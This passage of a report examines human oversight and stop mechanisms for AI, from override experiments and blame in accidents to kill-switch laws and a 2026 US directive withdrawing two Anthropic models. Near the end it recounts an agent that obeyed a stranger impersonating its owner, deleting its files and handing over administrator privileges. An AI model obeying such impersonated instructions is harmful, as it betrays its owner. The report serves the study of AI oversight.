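None of these experiments involved a process that could hurt anyone, and none used professionals. Dietvorst and colleagues say research with professional forecasters would be especially informative, and Bohlen and colleagues suggest medicine as a harder test. The driving experiments mostly measured how fast people took over, which doesn't show whether being able to take over made them trust the car. In the 2026 British mammography experiment, readers could disagree with the AI but still missed more cancers when it flagged nothing.

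### Which assurances people say they want

Surveys cover far more people than experiments, but they record only what people say they would do. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran the largest survey on this subject. It began in November 2024 and reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

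KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) gives the share who agreed that each of eight assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system:

| Assurance | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff in safe use | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
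| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system meets international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable | 82% |
| An independent third party has assured the system | 74% |

In these figures, people like the idea of an override just as much as nearly everything else on the list. Respondents didn't have to choose between assurances or give anything up for one, and most people will agree that a sensible precaution sounds reassuring. A better question would make people choose between two systems, for example by asking whether they would rather have their town's water supply run by one with an override or one with an independent inspection.

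Trust can also rest on safeguards that people know very little about. In the same survey, only 17 per cent were aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43 per cent, averaged over four questions, considered the existing laws and safeguards adequate. At least a quarter of the people surveyed must therefore have been satisfied without knowing of any such rule.

In KPMG's statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was the belief that safeguards are adequate, combined with confidence in the organisations using AI. This is a correlation, so the influence may also run the other way, with people who already trust AI assuming that the safeguards are adequate.

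### Trust in words and in use

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of people surveyed use AI regularly but only 46 per cent are willing to trust it. KPMG found that 66 per cent of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 42 per cent did so at least sometimes. More than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

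The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the differences in how much people use AI. The rest has other causes, such as convenience and pressure from work. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and employees under more strain at work were more likely to use it carelessly.

Someone can also override a system she trusts. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) uses an economic model to show how this can happen when a worker's employer is watching. If only skilled workers ever overruled the algorithm, doing so would mark a worker as skilled, so less skilled workers have a reason to do it too. The paper also notes that a worker who never overrides the algorithm may find it hard to justify keeping the job. In the model, workers override too often and forecasts become less accurate,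 even if everyone knows how good the algorithm is.

Researchers have to know when a system was right to tell whether trust in it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on it about as much as it deserves. A survey or a count of overrides is not enough on its own.

### A control that works and one that only reassures

An override is nominal if people have been told they can use it but it rarely changes the outcome in time. The button may not be connected to anything, or it may work but the operator has no gauge that shows when to press it. A nominal override can look the same to the operator as a working one until she needs it.

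Suppose the water plant's operator decides at the start of each shift whether to run the AI or the backup controller. The AI makes two dangerous errors a year if it runs all the time, and the plant has no accidents while the backup is running. She cannot intervene during a shift, so she is wary and runs the AI 40 per cent of the time, which leads to 0.8 accidents a year. The plant then installs an override, and she feels safe enough to run the AI 80 per cent of the time.

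- If the override fails on one demand in ten, the plant has 0.8 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.16 accidents a year.
- If it fails on nine demands in ten, the plant has 0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.44 accidents a year.

The second override nearly doubles the accident rate compared with having none. In general, an override lowers the accident rate only if

probability that it fails < reliance without it / reliance with it

In the plant's case, the limit is 0.4/0.8, or one half. If reliance rose from 32 to 76 per cent, as it did in the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the override would have to fail on fewer than 42 per cent of demands. If it rose from 47 to 70 per cent, as in their second experiment, the limit would be 67 per cent. Any decent relay meets these limits easily, but a person might not. In the British experiment, the median mammogram reader missed 61 per cent of the cancers that the AI had also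 missed.

The calculation assumes that a nominal override reassures people as much as a working one. The adjustment experiments make this plausible, since an allowance of 2 percentiles attracted nearly as many people as one of 10. They don't prove it, because even the smallest allowance worked as the researchers had promised, so people could like it without being deceived. By contrast, someone reassured by a disconnected stop switch has a false belief about what it does, and might give up that belief after a single test.

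### Green's review of oversight policies

Governments have relied heavily on the assumption that human oversight works. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies fall into three groups: those that restrict decisions made solely by a machine, those that require a person to keep discretion over the decision, and those that require the person's involvement to be meaningful.

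Green finds two flaws in policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. First, people mostly cannot do the job, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. Second, and as a result, these policies make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, since a person appears to be checking it. Officials and the public get a false sense of security, and vendors and agencies can escape responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who had the final say.

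The evidence for the first flaw is stronger than for the second. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report two experiments on judging criminal defendants. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements, particularly when they saw the advice before making up their own minds. The claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse algorithms is harder to test. Researchers would have to compare what agencies bought with and without such a rule, and agencies that write oversight rules probably differ in other ways too.

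Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. For the water plant, this might mean publishing the results of its surprise drills before the AI controls any pumps. Poor results would then delay the project rather than come to light after an accident.

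The older approach, keeping a human in the loop, is still popular. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as the safeguard that is quickly becoming the default in American policy on government AI, and argues that it deserves much closer scrutiny.

### Who takes the blame

When an override fails, people tend to ask why the operator didn't use it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the accident takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputations of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

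One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and concluded from their other instruments that there was too much water. They overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had put up with a faulty filter system for weeks, and designers had left a vital gauge out of the control room. The operators had full authority to override the safety system but lacked the information they needed to use that authority well.

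In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to take over. They pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot then fails, officially only the pilot can have malfunctioned.

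In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Investigators later reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features that would probably have stopped it in time, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

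Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and investigators blamed the software. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, the manufacturer was already known to be at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it.

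Elish chose these cases to explain a concept, so they can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. Limited control also doesn't remove all of an operator's responsibility. The Uber driver's job, for instance, was to watch the road. The concept is most useful before an accident, when a plant can compare what its operators will be held responsible for with what they can see and do. If the water plant's operator is responsible for the chlorine but has no gauge of her own, she would be blamed for errors she had no independent way to detect.

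### The case for keeping operators involved

Those who favour human involvement can reply that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. Green himself cites staff who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites case studies in which managers spotted and corrected poor statistical forecasts, and notes that people who choose between forecasting models are often good at avoiding the worst ones. This ability is relevant to safety overrides because their main purpose is to avoid the worst option.

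The bicycle experiment offers some support. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions. Luck probably explains part of this, because small random changes to 20 predictions will sometimes improve them. Participants who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model, so their changes made the predictions less accurate overall.

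People are more likely to improve on a machine's output when they have information the machine lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tightly limiting people's adjustments may do harm in such cases. But professional status alone doesn't guarantee better information. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Finding out what the other 10 per cent did differently would be more useful than giving every judge the same override or removing it from all of them.

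The argument from skill is that an operator who still makes decisions will be able to take over when she has to. This is sound, but a stop switch she uses twice a year gives her almost no practice. The regular manual work that Bainbridge recommended would give her far more, whether or not she has an override the rest of the time.

The strongest part of the reply is that someone who has lost a benefit or been refused parole may want a person who can listen, explain the decision and change it. A more accurate algorithm doesn't provide that. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. But they also warn that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee a fair hearing.

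A person named as answerable for a system must be able to see why it acted, have time to consider a complaint and have the power to reverse the decision. If she lacks these, the people affected can blame her but nobody can help them, and the responsibility belongs with whoever set up her job that way.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted trust

The adjustment experiments varied how much control people had but kept the algorithm's quality the same. To find out whether an override creates warranted trust, a study would have to vary the quality of both the AI and the override and measure whether people's reliance changed to match. For example, operators in a simulator of the water plant could work with a good or a bad AI, and with an override that works, one that does nothing, or none.

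Suppose that operators let the bad AI run 40 per cent of the time when they have no override and 70 per cent of the time when they have a working one. The important comparison is with an override that does nothing. If operators also let the AI run 70 per cent of the time with that one, their extra trust doesn't depend on whether the override works. If the figure is close to 40 per cent, they have noticed the difference and their trust is largely warranted.

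The researchers would need to record several things separately:

- how much operators say they trust the AI and, in a separate question, the override;
- how often they think each of them fails, compared with how often it does;
- when they let the AI run, and whether it was right on those occasions;
- how many dangerous errors they stopped in time, and how many good decisions they spoiled;
- how much harm resulted, compared with the same AI running without an override.

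Researchers should also ask operators to estimate their own skill. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues that people who overrate their own competence can find it harder to rely on AI appropriately. An operator might trust a working switch because she wrongly believes she would spot any overdose.

If each person made one decision, such a study would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in reliance from 70 to 60 per cent. Few industries could spare that many control room operators. Having each operator make many decisions would reduce the number needed, but the researchers would then have to account for differences between operators.

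Operators would also need a fair chance to learn whether the override works. If it is needed twice a year, an operator could go months without learning anything about it from experience. Researchers could let some operators test the override and show others its drill records, with good results for some and bad results for the rest. If operators rely on the AI just as much after seeing that the override failed in nine out of ten drills, better information alone won't calibrate their trust, and the plant will have to limit when they may run the AI.

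## What laws and official guidance require

The water plant's operator has few chances to find out whether her stop switch works, so she might reasonably trust it more if a law required it to work. Most current rules require only that a stop exist, or that someone use it when a risk appears. Few specify how reliable the stop must be, what proof is enough, or who may switch the AI back on.

### Seven binding rules out of forty

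Perez, whose study of AI incidents found that most harmful systems were never stopped, also examined the law. Any rule on stopping, in this account, has to answer four questions:

- Means: which parts of the system can someone stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Authority: who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- Evidence: what signs are enough to justify a stop?
- Expertise: whose knowledge counts in judging those signs?

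All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. It has a red button, anyone may press it, a trapped rider is enough evidence to do so, and nobody needs training to recognise the danger. The questions are harder for the water plant's AI because its vendor, a cloud company and the plant may each control part of it, and the vendor knows most about how the model fails.

Perez put these questions to forty laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding power to order a stop, a duty to carry one out or a requirement to build one in:

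| Law | Who stops it | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Overseer, deployer, provider or national authority | A risk or a breach of the rules | The system, or its sale |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider, by revoking a licence | A customer has altered the system so that it can't label its output as AI-made | That customer's use |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Provider or regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | The output or the service |
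| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Provider or regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| Korea's informatization act | The company, when a central agency asks | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Korea's AI act (2026) | The company, when the science minister orders it | A breach of the act's safety duties | The service |
| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | Developer, provider or state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

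The European, Vietnamese and older Korean laws apply to a running AI system. The other four are about cutting off a service or one customer's use of it, and the system may keep running elsewhere.

Korea's informatization act is unusual because a government agency, rather than the company, judges whether a danger is serious enough to request a shutdown. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this power could work in a real emergency, because any central agency can make the request and no dedicated body prepares for it.

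None of the seven laws covers the servers that run a deployed system, the chips inside them or their power supply. The laws also don't specify the order in which to stop a system's parts, who may authorise a restart, or what evidence is needed to authorise one.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build this in.

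The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the vendor of the water plant's AI could argue that its program is safe once it stops sending commands. But the town's water would still need dosing. A plant that buys such a system should therefore define a safe state in the contract, covering chlorine, pressure and what takes over from the AI.

The overseer works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. No public authority may press the stop button or order the overseer to press it.

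Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The threshold is fairly low, since the deployer doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove what caused the problem.

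Perez objects that the deployer depends on the provider for the evidence. The deployer monitors the system against instructions the provider writes, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find a risk. At the water plant, an operator who watches only the vendor's screen may miss a problem that a water sample taken by hand would reveal, and so never have a reason to suspend the system.

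A deployer that suspends the system stops only its own use. If 40 plants run the same AI, the other 39 keep using it until their own operators, the provider or an authority acts. The provider may have to disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. A national authority can order a withdrawal or recall, and the company may have up to 15 working days to carry it out. The Act also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to 15 days depending on the kind of incident. These periods suit errors that build up over weeks, but they are too long for an overdose at the plant, which reaches the town in six hours.

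The duty to act can also fall on a company that has little ability to do so. Under the Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. Suppose a local engineering firm substantially modifies the plant's AI while the original developer keeps running the model on its own servers. The engineering firm now has the provider's duties, but only the developer can switch off the model. The developer must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this obligation mainly to checks before sale.

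### What the EU accepts as proof

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to document the human oversight the system needs and the technical measures that make oversight possible. The instructions for use must also describe both. An authority can restrict or recall a system whose documents are missing.

The Act also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider sets in advance. It doesn't set a maximum probability that the stop will fail when used, so one provider could accept one failure in ten uses while another accepts only one in 10,000. The version adopted in 2024 lets providers assess their own compliance, without an outside body, for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including those in water supply.

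Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail of the Act's requirements. A system that meets an official harmonised standard counts as complying with the corresponding part of the Act unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management (how a company organises its work), in October 2026. The others are still in development.

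An AI vendor can already follow a standard for running its company, but it has no standard for showing that its stop button works. Industrial engineers have had such a standard for decades. A SIL 2 shutdown function has to fail on fewer than one demand in 100, and an assessor can check the failure rates and test intervals behind that figure.

### When the EU rules apply

Neither the stop button requirement nor the duty to suspend applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament cites the delay in writing standards as one reason for the postponement.

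The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as parts of hiring and critical infrastructure. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, reports that a high-risk system already on the market before these dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. A privately run water plant that installs an AI system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might therefore never be legally required to have a stop button.

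The Act may not treat the plant's AI as high-risk. Its high-risk list covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, and its introductory text describes such components as protecting people or equipment without being necessary for the system to function. An overdose monitor would probably qualify. The AI that sets the doses is less certain to qualify, although it is the part most likely to cause an overdose.

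### Guidance for industrial plants

Plant engineers can find more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published this voluntary guidance in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means equipment, such as pumps and valves, that monitors or controls physical processes.

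CISA and its partners advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. If an AI changes the control settings, the plant should add points at which a person has to step in, which can be based on safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. The agencies also conclude that plants "almost certainly" should not use AI such as large language models to make safety decisions.

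The plant is mainly responsible for stopping the AI. It should have a way to return any AI-run process to ordinary automation or manual control, and set thresholds for doing so. Its emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also suggest negotiating with vendors over when AI features can be switched off, and giving the operator control over switching them off.

A water plant could turn this advice into a written rule. For example, the backup controller might take over whenever the second chlorine analyser shows more than 4 milligrams per litre in three readings, or whenever the two analysers differ by more than 1 milligram per litre. The operator could still switch to the backup earlier if something looked wrong, but she would not have to decide on the spot whether she has "reason to consider" that there is a risk.

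The guidance says a plant should test the AI in stages, first on dedicated test equipment, then in more realistic trials, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, and only then in production. The plant should know how often the AI misses faults and raises false alarms, and compare the false alarms with how often real faults occur. At the invented water plant, that comparison showed that 26 of every 27 alarms would be false. But CISA and its partners set no pass marks, so two plants could follow the guidance and have very different shutdown systems.

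They also do not specify who may restart the AI. They advise keeping a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. The plant would have to set any other conditions for a restart itself, perhaps by requiring a clean sensor, a normal result from a hand-drawn sample and the signature of an engineer from another shift.

The agencies emphasize human involvement. They list better error detection and increased trust among its benefits, and warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. Greater trust doesn't always come with better error detection. In the forecasting experiments, people trusted a model more when they could adjust it, even though their adjustments often made its forecasts worse. A plant should therefore count the errors its operators catch rather than treat their confidence in the system as a sign that oversight works.

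### A broad stop in June 2026

The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 without using a law written for the purpose. According to Perez's reconstruction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It also gave the same model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5.

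Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans and people who were using Mythos to defend computer systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also reports that the export controls temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's new models.

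The government cited national security and a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards, but disclosed no specific finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts".

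Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Even a narrow method can be serious if it gives people access to something dangerous. But if other public models could do the same things, withdrawing Anthropic's two models would have reduced the danger only slightly. The government had not published the evidence that would settle this, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its models back.

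The restart was more orderly than the stop. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the demonstrated method, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez notes that laws on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged restart.

Both sides at least knew which fault had to be fixed before the models could return. But a filter that blocks one known method doesn't rule out others, just as cleaning the plant's sensor removes only one cause of an overdose. Returning the models in stages gives people time to find other problems while fewer users are exposed.

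### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, a month after the directive, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a specific legal power to stop AI. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security.

A proposed bipartisan bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

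*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The triggers include a loss of control over the system, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Under the second trigger, an official could stop a disaster from continuing or happening again, but could not prevent the initial harm.

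According to Perez, the bill is the first American proposal that would let officials stop an AI system already in use, and in some respects it is more complete than any existing law. A company under an order would have to preserve the model and its records, which investigators would need. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Orders would have no time limit, and the bill sets no conditions for resuming operation. The Secretary would define the required abilities in later rules, and much would depend on whether those rules called for tests or only a written assurance.

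The bill remained in committee in mid-September, according to Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal, along with a Senate bill and kill switch legislation from Representative Kean.

### California and the United Kingdom

California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down a large model, its training and every copy they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

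On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues count it among recent proposals to require such switches. Advancing the creation of a switch is a more modest step than S.B. 1047, which would have required one by law.

In the same month, the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026). The headline quotes the objection that superintelligent systems created in the United States would overwhelm people in Britain anyway.

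A British shutdown order might not reach a data centre in Texas, which is a reasonable objection to relying on a national switch against the most powerful AI. The objection doesn't apply to a relay at a British water plant, which disconnects the AI wherever the model runs. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes Britain as relying on existing regulators for each sector. Those regulators could require working shutdown controls in their own industries without a national kill switch.

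### The case for requiring a stop

Supporters of a mandate can cite Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, who told Hall that companies lack incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is easy, because a shutdown carries operational and competitive costs. A legal duty would apply to competitors too, and would give an engineer some backing when they want to stop a system and a manager doesn't.

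Company policies do little to fill the gap. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include promises to delay or withhold development or release, but none provides for halting a model already in service. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. These precautions may have been sensible, but OpenAI itself wrote the rule, judged the evidence and decided what counted as a pause.

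A duty to build in a stop mechanism matters most where machines can physically hurt people. In Perez's incident data, those were the cases where the technology to stop the system was usually missing, so a law that only let an official order a stop would have achieved little.

### Disruption to services that depend on AI

A mandated stop can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original problem. Suppose an official orders a shutdown of a model used by 40 water plants, and each plant's fallback has a one in 20 chance of failing. On average, two fallbacks would fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 per cent. During a regional flood the failures wouldn't be independent, and many fallbacks could fail together.

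Some proposals would make a broad stop even easier to trigger. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a signal each minute to keep running. A fault in the signalling system would then cause a stop, as with the water plant's signed permission to run, but this stop would shut down everything that relies on those chips.

The official giving the order therefore needs to know which services depend on the system and whether they can keep running without it. Perez finds that neither AI laws nor existing rules on business continuity require hospitals, banks or utilities to keep essential services running without AI, and proposes requiring them to maintain a minimum level of service. For the water plant, this could mean supplying safe water at lower pressure for several days. Without such a duty, a mandate to stop AI may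 only shift the harm elsewhere.

Perez also suggests that the law could require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for instance by holding a bank transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. This would make a stop less urgent. The water plant's tank already provides such a delay for chlorine.

### Misuse of the power

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, or could act on weak evidence. The June directive doesn't prove that either happened, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because no finding was published. Perez proposes that an emergency order should state its reasons, specify which activity must stop, set the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows it is still needed. Affected companies should also get a prompt review.

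These safeguards could delay a stop if the authority had to satisfy them all first. It would be better to let an urgent order take effect immediately and require the authority to justify it soon afterwards, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would do with its five-day review. An unjustified stop would then last only days, which could still be too long for a hospital.

Criminals could also misuse a stop command. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A law that requires a remote stop should therefore also require stop commands to be authenticated.

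### False assurance

A law requiring kill switches could make the public feel safer without making AI systems safer. Green found this problem in policies that require human oversight, where having an overseer made it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. A mandatory kill switch could have the same effect if officials check only that it exists.

Several of the experts Hall interviewed thought the idea of a single switch was misleading. Nitzberg called an AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School said that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong, and that those without the right policies have "no prayer". Vermeer was more optimistic about local stops, which can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but thought a global one would be almost impossible. A law that uses the same word for both may lead people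 to expect a global switch, which has to reach data centres around the world, to be as reliable as a local one.

Prabhakar and colleagues, who compare national AI policies, do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance. Regulators could likewise ask for more than a vendor's description of its stop button. They could ask the water plant for its relay's failure rate, the results of its fallback drills in flood season and the name of the person who approves a restart. They could also ask for 29 surprise drills without a failure, which would support a miss rate below one in ten. Europe's standards bodies could still include requirements like these in their unfinished standards.
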